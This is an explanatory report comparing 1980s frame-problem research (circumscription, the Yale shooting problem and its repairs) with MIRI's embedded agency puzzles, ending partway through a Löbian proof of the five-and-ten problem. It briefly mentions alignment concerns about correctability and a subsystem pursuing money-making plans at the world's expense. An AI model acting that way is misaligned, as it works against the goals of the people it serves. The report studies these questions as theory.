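# The 1980s frame problem puzzles and today's embedded agency puzzles compared

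## The two research programmes and why they are compared

The frame problem is the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969, and in the 1980s many researchers who hoped to build artificial intelligence (AI) on formal logic worked on it. They tested their theories on stories of a few sentences each.

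Embedded agency is a newer problem that comes from research on the safety of advanced AI. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same material. Nobody yet has a satisfactory mathematical account of how such an agent should reason and choose. Researchers have worked on pieces of the problem since about 2009, and they also use very short stories as tests. In both fields, one researcher would find a story on which the best available theory gave an absurd answer, another would repair the theory, and someone would soon find a story that defeated the repaired version.

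Work on the frame problem puzzles of the 1980s has largely ended, so we can see which of them led to lasting results, while work on the embedded agency puzzles is still under way. Comparing the two can help us judge what a field can expect to get from work on small puzzles.

### The frame problem

If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, anyone would assume without thinking about it that he is still awake. A program that works by logical deduction can reach that conclusion only from premises from which it follows, and the obvious premises are not enough.

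McCarthy's notation for such stories is the situation calculus. A situation is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and an action leads from one situation to the next. Holds(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when action a happens in s. Two axioms give the effects of John's actions:

- Holds(Awake, Result(WakeUp, s))
- Holds(Fed, Result(EatBreakfast, s))

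It follows from the axioms that John is awake before breakfast and fed after it, but not that he is still awake after it. This is because a classical proof has to hold in every world the axioms allow, including one in which eating sends him to sleep.

Adding an axiom that a person who is awake stays awake after eating breakfast can close the gap. Logicians call this a frame axiom. But because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*). A household robot with 100 actions and 200 properties to track would need nearly 20,000 axioms about what does not change. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that people plainly do not reason this way, since nobody who lifts one block off another stops to recall that the lower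 block is still as far from the Sun as before. He also points out that frame axioms depend on context; the breakfast axiom, for example, is false if the coffee contains a sleeping pill.

Researchers would like to state one general rule, which they call the common sense law of inertia, that things stay as they are unless there is some reason for them to change. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions, and each new exception should remove some conclusion a reasoner had already drawn.

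### Reasoning by default

In a nonmonotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. A reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion when told that Tweety is also an ostrich. The frame problem was only one reason for wanting such a logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* also mentions databases, where a system that finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna answers that there is none, although it has no proof of that.

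Three papers published in 1980 founded the subject. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle extended logic with an operator for what a reasoner can consistently suppose. Raymond Reiter's default logic added rules of inference that apply unless something blocks them. He could replace the whole table of frame axioms with a single rule scheme: if f holds now, and it is consistent to assume that f will hold after the action, then the reasoner concludes that it will.

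McCarthy's contribution was circumscription. When he and others applied it to the frame problem, they wrote the law of inertia with a predicate Ab, for "abnormal":

¬Ab(f, a, s) → [Holds(f, s) ↔ Holds(f, Result(a, s))]

If nothing is abnormal about fact f when action a happens in situation s, then f is true afterwards if and only if it was true before. This axiom alone doesn't establish that any fact persists, because it allows everything to be abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that as few things as possible are abnormal. In logic, a model is a way of making all the axioms true. A model is minimal if no other model has a smaller set of abnormalities, and a conclusion follows under circumscription if it holds in every minimal model.

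Suppose John starts out asleep. Waking changes whether he is awake, so every model contains that abnormality. A model in which he falls asleep again during breakfast contains one more, which can be removed without violating any axiom. That model is therefore not minimal and is excluded. In the remaining models, John is awake after breakfast. Now add the premise that his coffee contains a pill that puts him to sleep. Every model then contains the extra abnormality, and the conclusion that he stays awake disappears, as it should.

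In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample to this apparent solution, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a victim, but the same reasoning fails to conclude that the victim dies.

Opinions differ on how well the field recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", while Gryz describes a series of solutions, each of which critics showed to be incomplete. Gryz relies on a 1996 survey by Leora Morgenstern, whereas the encyclopedia covers work up to 2015, so its verdict on the technical problem deserves more weight. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor also used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a mind can tell which of its beliefs it must reconsider after an action. That question is still in dispute, but the puzzles of the 1980s were about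 the technical problem.

### Agents inside their world

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of idealized agents for use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its best-known programme is that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) posed three challenges for anyone building a machine smarter than its makers: making it reliably pursue the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that it helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They concentrated on reliability because they thought it had the most questions that researchers could work on immediately.

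Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim for general intelligence to what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine searches the tree of all possible continuations and backtracks from the bad ones. No computer can build the full tree, but a designer who lacks the idea of it cannot say what a practical chess program approximates, or why anyone should trust its shortcuts. In a related paper on decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein granted that a procedure which always identifies the best decision "could not be run"; its use would be to show that somebody had understood the question. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argued that two standard formulations of decision theory are unfit to serve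 even as the ideal.

*Embedded Agency*, a survey by two other MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), explains why the standard ideal fails for a machine in the real world. It begins with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output.

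Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a respectable theory of agents like Alexei. It describes an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. The agent gives an environment described by a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it uses these weights to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. The agent is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

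Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, so she is too small to hold an accurate model of it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. It needs at least one hypothesis that is right in detail, and Emmy is too small to hold one. Her choice is also a fact about the world. She will take exactly one action, and it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take.

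Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas, while insisting that these are sides of one problem:

- **Decision theory** deals with how to choose when the world is not a function of one's choice. It includes logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation, such as the agent's own program, gave an output that it does not in fact give.
- **Embedded world-models** are models small enough to fit inside the agent. Here the open questions include how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to prove.
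- **Robust delegation** is the predicament of an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and wants the successor to go on serving its goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about keeping the agent's own parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a subsystem to make money, and that subsystem might then propose plans which make money at the world's expense.

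Most of the famous embedded agency puzzles belong to decision theory. In the five-and-ten problem, for instance, an agent that can prove things about its own program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and valid reasoning leads it to take the five.

MIRI did not expect solutions to these problems to tell engineers how to build a safe machine. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described the aim as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he was no longer confused, because mathematicians since 1700 had worked out coherent concepts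 that he could learn without Georg Cantor's talent. One person can therefore achieve deconfusion and pass it on to others. But it is hard to measure, and Soares admitted that for the time being researchers had to recognise it mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations to support it.

### The puzzle cycle

This report uses the term "puzzle cycle" for a pattern that occurs in both fields but has no name in either. Someone describes a small scenario, a formal theory gives the wrong answer, someone repairs the theory, and the repaired theory fails on a new scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and AI contains a short example from the late 1990s.

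A driver turns on the ignition of a car whose battery is good and whose engine is not running. The only law is that the engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery is not dead. Everybody expects the engine to start. But in classical logic this law is equivalent to a reversed one, that the battery is dead if the ignition is on and the engine is not running. A theory that only minimizes the number of changes therefore allows an outcome in which the engine stays off and the battery dies when the key is turned. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz devised a formal language in which such laws work in only one direction, so the car starts. The reversed law is still true, and a mechanic would use it to explain why a car had failed to start. But adding it as a separate law again allows the outcome in which the battery dies. The next repair was to give the language an explicit notion of causation.

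The value of each turn of this cycle depends on three things that the scenario alone does not determine. The first is whether people agree on the right answer, which is easy with the car and much harder with some of the decision puzzles. The second is whether someone proves a general theorem showing that the repair works for a precisely defined class of problems. The third is whether working systems use the result.

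The logicians used scenarios as benchmarks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scenarios were simple and fairly realistic, the right conclusion about each was clear from common sense, and the task was to find a general and well-motivated formalism that reached the same conclusions. Researchers built up a library of these scenarios, with names like the Stolen Car, the Stuffy Room and the Walking Turkey, and Erik Sandewall systematically tested a range of temporal logics against a large collection. Philosophical logicians had used small examples for decades, but mostly as illustrations, whereas AI researchers used them as tests that a theory could fail.

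In agent foundations, puzzles have more often served to show that a concept is missing. Soares and Fallenstein ask what "would happen" if a deterministic agent in a deterministic world did something it will not do. The aim is a new definition. They explicitly describe working on "small toy problems, in the hopes that insight gained there will generalize" only for corrigibility, the study of agents that accept correction, though their account of how machines might reason about smarter successors also relies on toy models. People may disagree about whether a missing concept has been found, whereas a benchmark has a clear pass or fail result.

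### Earlier comparisons

No paper or forum discussion appears to compare the two episodes at any length. MIRI's writings barely mention the older one. The bibliography of the Soares and Fallenstein agenda lists McCarthy once, as a co-author of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on AI. It doesn't include the three founding papers of nonmonotonic logic or Hanks and McDermott's paper. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI hoped to find transparent parts of cognition "without being GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", the logicians' approach), but he did not discuss what had gone wrong with it. The parallels between the two episodes are therefore inferences from the two literatures, except where a named author draws one.

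One such inference concerns the content of the problems. The frame problem is about which facts to hold fixed when an action happens, and the problem of logical counterfactuals is about which facts to hold fixed when one imagines a different action. The default in both cases is to leave everything else alone. Soares and Fallenstein give a case where they think this default misleads. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If one imagines changing the agent's move while holding the copy's move fixed, betrayal looks best. But the copy runs the same program, so it must make the same move. This case puts the default itself in question, whereas with John and his breakfast nobody doubted that the default was right and the difficulty was to write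 it down.

Researchers in both programmes also justified their work in similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCarthy held that a logical formalization helps people understand a reasoning problem even if the eventual program does not reason by logic, and that nobody could implement a solution without that understanding. Soares and Fallenstein likewise wanted a formal description of the problem before anyone relied on practical heuristics, but their claim was weaker. They thought engineers might well reach superhuman intelligence with methods they did not understand, and that such a system would be unlikely to share human interests. The success of machines that learn from data counts heavily against McCarthy's claim, but not against Soares and Fallenstein's, because they had allowed for success without understanding.

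## The Yale shooting problem and its repairs

By the mid-1980s researchers could choose between three nonmonotonic logics, and many assumed that any of them would deal with the frame problem. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, noticed that hardly anyone had checked. Logicians were studying the logics' technical properties, while people writing programs to understand stories or conversations used default rules informally, hoping a logic would eventually justify them. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott wrote axioms for a story of three events and worked out exactly what followed from them. They chose a story about change over time because people have strong intuitions about what should follow, so it would be clear whether the logics had succeeded.

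In the story, a man is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. Hanks and McDermott gave the victim no name, but later papers call him Fred. Nothing of interest happens during the wait, so the gun should still be loaded afterwards and Fred should die. Most researchers accepted that answer, although Patrick Hayes later denied that the failure to derive it was a problem.

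### The four axioms

In the notation of the situation calculus, where S0 is the initial situation and s, f and e stand for any situation, fact and event, the axioms are:

1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. Holds(Loaded, s) → [Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))]
4. [Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s)] → Holds(f, Result(e, s))

By axiom 1, Fred is alive at the start. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded after any loading event. By axiom 3, if someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive. Without that abnormality, the law of inertia would imply that he is still alive after the shot. Axiom 4 is the law of inertia, in a form that applies only to facts that are true before the event.

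Loading in S0 results in S1, waiting in S1 results in S2, and shooting in S2 results in S3. In classical logic, the axioms imply that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but they imply nothing about S2 or S3, because they do not rule out abnormalities in the loading or the waiting. Circumscription is meant to fill this gap. None of the axioms makes waiting abnormal for any fact, so Hanks and McDermott expected every fact to persist through it.

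### Two minimal models

One way to build a minimal model is to start at S0 and work forwards, assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it.

- Nothing requires loading the gun to be abnormal for Fred's being alive. Assume that it is not, and by axiom 4 he is alive in S1. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S1.
- Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal for either fact. Assume that it is not, and Fred is alive and the gun loaded in S2.
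- Because the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal for Fred's being alive, and he is dead in S3.

This death model contains one abnormality, Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2). It is the outcome everyone expects, except that the gun is still loaded after the shot, because no axiom makes shooting unload it.

It is equally possible to start at the end of the story and work backwards.

- Nothing so far requires the shooting to be abnormal for Fred's being alive. Assume that it is not.
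- By axiom 3, a loaded gun in S2 would have made the shooting abnormal. So the gun is not loaded in S2.
- By axiom 2 the gun was loaded in S1. By axiom 4 it could only have stopped being loaded if the waiting was abnormal for it.
- Assume that neither loading nor waiting is abnormal for Fred's being alive. He is then alive in S1 and S2, and he survives the shot.

This survival model also contains one abnormality, Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). The gun has become unloaded while nothing was happening.

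| | Death model | Survival model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | Shooting ends Fred's being alive | Waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

Both models satisfy all four axioms, and both are minimal. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal; if it is not, axiom 4 makes the waiting abnormal. So every model has at least one of these abnormalities, and a model with only one cannot lose it without gaining the other. (This counts only the events of the story. The axioms also imply that shooting straight after loading would be abnormal, but that is the same in every model.) Circumscription compares sets of abnormalities by inclusion, and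 neither model's set contains the other's. A conclusion has to hold in both models, so we can derive that Fred is alive in S2, but not whether he is alive in S3.

In the story of John's breakfast, the unwanted abnormality could be removed without any axiom forcing a new one. Here, removing either abnormality forces the other. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, checked this with a slightly different set of axioms. In his version of the survival model, five states or events end, and the axioms force four of those endings. If one removes the fifth, in which the gun stops being loaded, one can prove that Fred dies instead. Mott thought this result acutely embarrassing for McCarthy, because circumscription was supposed to exclude this kind of absurd possibility.

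The details of the axioms matter little. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) used a simpler version in which the gun is loaded from the start, and found a third minimal model, in which Fred dies during the wait. Hanks and McDermott's axiom 3 rules this model out because it makes any shot from a loaded gun abnormal even if Fred is already dead, so an early death does not avoid that abnormality. Baker and Ginsberg also noticed that the original axioms never connect Alive with Dead, so nobody could derive from them that Fred is no longer alive. They treated this as a flaw in the wording of the puzzle. Their own version does not have this flaw, but it still fails in the same way.

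### The same failure in other logics

To test whether circumscription alone was to blame, Hanks and McDermott also tried the story in Reiter's default logic. They replaced the minimization of abnormality with a rule to assume that something is not abnormal whenever that assumption is consistent. In default logic, the counterpart of a minimal model is an extension, a coherent set of beliefs that contains the axioms, their consequences, and the conclusions of every applicable default. The story has two extensions, which match the death model and the survival model. The logic that McDermott had developed with Doyle gave the same two outcomes, so it failed too. In an earlier and longer report, Hanks and McDermott had also replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time, and found the same problem in all three logics.

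Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning inside it until new information forces a change. On that view, a reasoner could choose the extension in which Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott objected that default logic has no procedure for isolating a single extension. A logic that produces one sensible extension and one absurd one, with no way to tell them apart, does not adequately represent the problem. They therefore counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension.

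Having several extensions is not always a fault. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans are normally not pacifists, and that Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in another, so no conclusion follows about his pacifism, which seems right. John McCarthy made this point in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), his comments on the Yale report. He wrote that he had never wanted a unique minimal model in every case, and that circumscription handles the Nixon case correctly. But he accepted that the shooting story was different. Nixon falls under two rules with opposite conclusions, whereas the shooting story has a single rule and an obviously right answer. The conflict is between two applications of that rule, because assuming that one event is normal makes it possible to deduce that another is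 abnormal.

### What Hanks and McDermott concluded

The two constructions differ only in the order of the normality assumptions, which runs from the earliest event to the latest for the death model and in reverse for the survival model. So the models that match common sense are those in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called these models chronologically minimal. Neither circumscription in its published forms nor the other two logics could express this preference. Hanks and McDermott concluded that the three logics inherently could not represent this kind of reasoning.

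Hanks and McDermott also thought that adding the preference would not rescue the original idea. Circumscription was attractive because it promised one simple addition to classical logic that would serve for every problem. If a logician first has to work out which models are intended and then write a special axiom to select them, the choice of models is the real theory of reasoning, and the axiom only records it. In their words, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around." They allowed that things would be different if the axiom led to further conclusions that nobody had foreseen. But the consequences of circumscription were very hard to work out for any theory of reasonable size, and those that were worked out were often not the intended ones. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the revised version of their paper, adds that so far people had used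 circumscribed theories only by starting from the conclusion they wanted and checking that it followed.

This complaint is a warning for any field that tests theories on puzzles, including agent foundations. If a theorist adopts a rule because it gives the accepted answer to a puzzle, getting that answer is no evidence for the rule. The evidence has to come from cases the theorist did not have in mind, or from reasons for the rule that do not depend on the puzzle.

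The example could not support the claim that the logics were inherently incapable. McCarthy wrote to Hanks and McDermott that he was "surprised at the generality of your pessimistic conclusions about logic", given how little evidence they had. He thought all three logics might handle the story with different axioms, for example by "reifying causes", which means treating causes as objects that the axioms can refer to. He said that a definite negative result would require finding a general property of the reasoning that no system based on logic could have, and that researchers had done this once before, when they realised that commonsense reasoning is nonmonotonic. In his *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (November 1986), he also told Shoham that chronological minimization could be written as a formula of second-order logic, which allows statements about all predicates as well as about all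 objects. Logic could therefore express the preference, but this did not answer the complaint about where the preference came from.

### Repairs based on the order of time

The most direct repair was to build the preference for late abnormalities into the logic. Shoham did this by minimizing what is known about each situation, earliest first, rather than what is true in it. Hanks and McDermott reported that he showed each theory in a restricted class has a unique chronologically minimal model. Shoham later made this one instance of a general framework, which *Efficient reasoning about rich temporal domains* describes. In his "preference logics", a conclusion follows if it holds in all the most preferred models, and any suitable ordering can serve as the preference. This generality makes Hanks and McDermott's complaint more pressing, because a logic that accepts almost any ordering provides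 no reason to choose one.

Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, gave an easy-to-follow version. He called the moment a fact stops being true a clipping. Two models are compared at the earliest time their clippings differ, and a model is worse if it has all the other's clippings at that time and at least one more. In the survival model, a clipping occurs before the shot, when the gun stops being loaded. In the death model, nothing is clipped until the shot takes effect. The death model is therefore better, and it follows that Fred dies.

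Kautz published a counterexample in the same paper, which became known as the stolen car problem. He parks his car in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. His rule puts the disappearance as late as possible, so it implies that the car was there until the last instant before he learned of its absence. But a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked. There is no common-sense reason to prefer any particular time, and the right conclusion is that the car disappeared at some time between the morning and time 1000. Kautz concluded that the ordering works on many stories only because causes come before their effects, and that a proper treatment of persistence would need "a richer theory of causation."

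Chronological minimization selects the wrong event in the Stanford murder mystery, which Baker and Ginsberg presented as a variant of an example by Kautz. We know that Fred was alive, that someone fired a gun at him and then waited, and that Fred was dead at the end of the wait, but we don't know whether the gun was loaded. Anyone would infer that it was, and that the shot killed him. But in another model, the gun was empty and Fred died for no reason during the wait. Chronological minimization prefers this model because his death comes later in it. Reversing the preference, so that abnormalities happen as early as possible, makes Fred die at the moment of the shot. It still does not follow that the gun was loaded, because an unexplained death could coincide with firing an empty gun.

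An ordering by time suits problems like the Yale story, where the task is to predict what will happen. In the murder mystery, the task is to infer what must have happened. Baker and Ginsberg doubted that practical problems could be sorted neatly into these two kinds.

Vladimir Lifschitz's *Pointwise Circumscription* (1986) also used time, but within a more general method. It replaced the single condition that the whole set of abnormalities be as small as possible with a separate condition for each point, which in the shooting story is a combination of a fact, an event and a situation. Each condition forbids an abnormality at its point if that abnormality could be removed, and whoever writes the theory can specify what else may change to remove it. Letting later points change while keeping earlier ones fixed solves the shooting problem. The abnormality during the wait can then be removed from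 the survival model, because Fred's later death is a permitted change. The abnormality at the shooting cannot be removed from the death model, because that would require a change to the gun at an earlier point.

According to McCarthy's notes, Lifschitz had devised the method for a similar example about moving blocks, so he had not simply fitted it to the shooting story. The method is more flexible than chronological minimization and includes ordinary circumscription as a special case. But when the order is based on time, Baker and Ginsberg's objection also applies, and the method gives the wrong answer to the murder mystery. Hanks and McDermott objected that it needs a complicated axiom written for the particular problem, whereas circumscription was meant to make such axioms unnecessary.

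### Causes and states

Other researchers, including Brian Haugh and, in later work, Lifschitz, took up the idea McCarthy had mentioned in his letter. They stated explicitly which actions cause which facts to change, required every change to have a cause, and then minimized the set of causal laws instead of the set of abnormalities. The axioms include a law that shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, but no law that waiting unloads a gun. A world in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait would need a new causal law, so it is excluded. The method also solves the murder mystery, because the only explanation of Fred's death that needs no new law is that the gun was loaded.

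Baker and Ginsberg found a weakness in this method too. Suppose we add that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. Shooting him should then cause him to be dead, without a separate law saying so. But minimizing the causal laws also allows a theory in which loading the gun causes Fred to die. Working out the indirect effects of an action is known as the ramification problem. Researchers had proposed several remedies by 1989, but Baker and Ginsberg found none completely satisfactory. Stein and Morgenstern (1989) proposed a different repair, a theory in which an action happens only if something motivates it. They reported that it solved the shooting problem and answered questions about why an unexpected outcome had occurred.

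Andrew Baker kept minimization but let the situation that results from an event vary during it. His repair first appeared at a conference in 1989, and he later revised it as *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*. Ordinary circumscription holds fixed which situation results from which event when comparing models. If one tries to remove the waiting's abnormality from the survival model, waiting must still lead to S2, so the gun is now loaded in S2 and the shooting there becomes abnormal. Under Baker's version, waiting in S1 can instead lead to another situation in which Fred is alive, the gun is loaded, and shooting was already abnormal. This removes the waiting's abnormality without adding a new one.

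The version by Baker and Ginsberg expresses the same idea more directly. They argued that whether an event is abnormal should depend only on the state of the world when it happens, not on how the world got into that state. The shooting story has four possible states, since Fred is alive or dead and the gun is loaded or unloaded. An additional axiom guarantees that each state holds in some situation, even if the story never reaches it. Every model must therefore contain the abnormality that shooting ends Fred's life when he is alive and the gun is loaded, even the survival model, where nobody fires a loaded gun. The death model has no other abnormality, but in the survival model waiting also unloads the gun, which is a second one. The survival model is therefore no longer minimal, and it follows that Fred dies. In the murder mystery, an empty gun would require an additional abnormality, so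 it follows that the gun was loaded.

Baker and Ginsberg also tried their method on a world of three blocks, where a move can fail because something is on top of the block or occupies its destination. The additional axiom caused a problem here because it guaranteed a situation for every combination of locations, including those with two blocks in the same place, which another axiom forbids. They added a predicate for inconsistent states, which had to be minimized before anything else. The method then gave the right results and handled the indirect effects of moving a block without special rules. But whoever wrote the theory still had to say which facts make up a state, and the method worked only for complete descriptions of states. A planning program usually has only partial knowledge of the situations it is aiming for, so Ginsberg was already working on an extension to partial descriptions.

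### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Reiter's 1991 repair uses explanation closure instead of minimization. In this approach, the theory lists all the events that could explain a change in each fact. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates it with people in a room. Suppose the only effect axiom is that anyone who enters the room is in it afterwards. A mechanical procedure can generate two more axioms from the form of this one. One is that anyone who is in the room now but was not before must have entered. The other is that anyone who was in the room before is still in it, because no action removes people from the room.

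Reiter combined the effects of actions and the explanations of changes into a single axiom for each fact, called a successor-state axiom. He wrote do(a, s) for the situation that results when action a happens in situation s, and treated each fact as a predicate of situations. For the shooting story the axioms are:

- Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)
- Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

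The sign ≡ means "if and only if". According to the axiom for Loaded, the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it or it was already loaded. According to the axiom for Alive, Fred is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. We must also assume that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions.

Suppose that Fred is alive and the gun is not loaded in S0. In S1, the gun is loaded because the action was load, and Fred is alive because he was alive before and the action was not shoot. After the wait, in S2, the gun is still loaded because it was loaded before, and Fred is still alive. When someone then shoots the loaded gun, the right-hand side of the axiom for Alive is false, so Fred is not alive in S3. Each step is an ordinary deduction in classical logic. The model in which Fred survives does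 not satisfy the axioms, because its gun is loaded in S1 and unloaded in S2 with only a wait between them, which the axiom for Loaded rules out.

The same axioms solve the murder mystery. Fred is dead after the shot and the wait. Waiting cannot change whether he is alive, so he was already dead after the shot. He was alive before it, and by the axiom for Alive, only a shot from a loaded gun could have killed him, so the gun was loaded. For the stolen car, we can write an axiom saying that a parked car stays where it is unless someone drives it away or steals it. If the story leaves open what happened during the day, it follows that someone drove or stole the car at some point, and the time is correctly left undetermined.

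Successor-state axioms also make theories much shorter. The household robot needs 200 of them, one for each property, instead of nearly 20,000 frame axioms, although some may be long. But the author must know in advance every action that can affect a property. If the robot acquires a new action, such as unloading the gun, someone has to rewrite the axiom for Loaded. Because the logic is monotonic, adding a premise about unloading to the old axioms would produce a contradiction in any story where someone successfully unloads the gun. The author still assumes by default that the list of causes is complete, but does so when writing the axioms, outside the logic. Some domains also have laws that do not fit the required form. Reiter acknowledged this in his paper's title, which calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)".

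### What came of the puzzle

In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg wrote that the Yale shooting problem had drawn so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could add. They also wrote that later analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most of the proposed solutions. Progress was quick because the test stories were short enough for researchers to try out repairs in conversation, but a repair that worked on one story could fail on the next. Erik Sandewall later addressed this weakness by assessing methods on whole classes of problems.

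Hanks and McDermott used the puzzle to expose a fault shared by the three main nonmonotonic logics of the time, and that part of their argument has held up. McCarthy had hoped that minimizing abnormality would give the right results for a world in which blocks can be moved and painted. As Lifschitz recounts, this approach failed even on the shooting story, which is much simpler than the blocks world.

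Hanks and McDermott's conclusion about default logic in general has not held up. Lifschitz points out that they never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem in 1980. They translated McCarthy's abnormality axioms into default logic, whereas Reiter's rule mentions no abnormalities and lets a reasoner assume directly that a fact persists.

Reiter's default alone would not have solved the problem, because if the law about shooting is an ordinary implication, it can still be used backwards. A reasoner can use the default to conclude that Fred stays alive, then infer that the gun was not loaded when it was fired, which prevents it from using the default to conclude that the gun stays loaded. To prevent this, the law has to be a one-way rule, like Gelfond and Lifschitz's law about the car's ignition. The later work that Lifschitz describes uses rules of this kind, and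 he considers Reiter's default exonerated. The programming language Prolog also uses its rules in one direction only, which probably explains why it gave the right answer when Mott ran his version of the story, a result that puzzled him.

Several of these repairs add information about which events can change which facts, which the original axioms lacked. Haugh and Lifschitz stated it as causal laws, Reiter stated it as a complete list of causes for each fact, and the one-way rules express it through their direction. McCarthy had suggested something similar in January 1986, before the conference paper appeared, and Kautz reached the same view from his missing car example. Baker's repair, however, gives the right answer without explicitly mentioning causes. The puzzle therefore showed that preferring fewer changes is not enough, but it did not prove that causal information is necessary. McDermott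 went further and turned against the whole logic-based programme in *A critique of pure reason* (1987), but most of the researchers who had answered his puzzle kept working in logic.

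## The five-and-ten problem and its repairs

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but it takes the five because it knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each action would yield. The puzzle, as in the story of Fred and the gun, is that a reasonable-looking formal theory fails to give the obvious answer.

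### The agent and the Löbian argument

Demski and Garrabrant state the problem as two short programs. The universe program, U, pays out whatever the agent chooses, so U() = 5 if A() = 5, and U() = 10 if A() = 10. The agent program, A, has the source code of both programs, including its own. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10:

[A() = 5 → U() = x] ∧ [A() = 10 → U() = y]

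Each such sentence gives a payoff for each action. If the agent proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The proofs use a formal system strong enough to describe what programs do, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

Anyone who reads the two programs would expect the agent to take the ten, since it pays more. But the arrow is the "if … then" of classical logic, which makes a sentence true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent takes the five, the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars."

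This oddity does harm because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "there is a proof of P in the system", then by Löb's theorem the system proves □P → P only when it also proves P. One might expect it to prove □P → P for every sentence P, because whatever it proves ought to be true. For example, if P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

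Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent can find in the time it has.
2. P has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.
3. The universe pays what the agent chose, so the agent gets 5. The first half of P is true.
4. The agent did not take the ten. The second half of P has a false first part, so it is true as well.
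5. P is therefore true. Steps 1 to 4 show that if P is provable, then P.
6. These steps rely only on the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. It proves □P → P.
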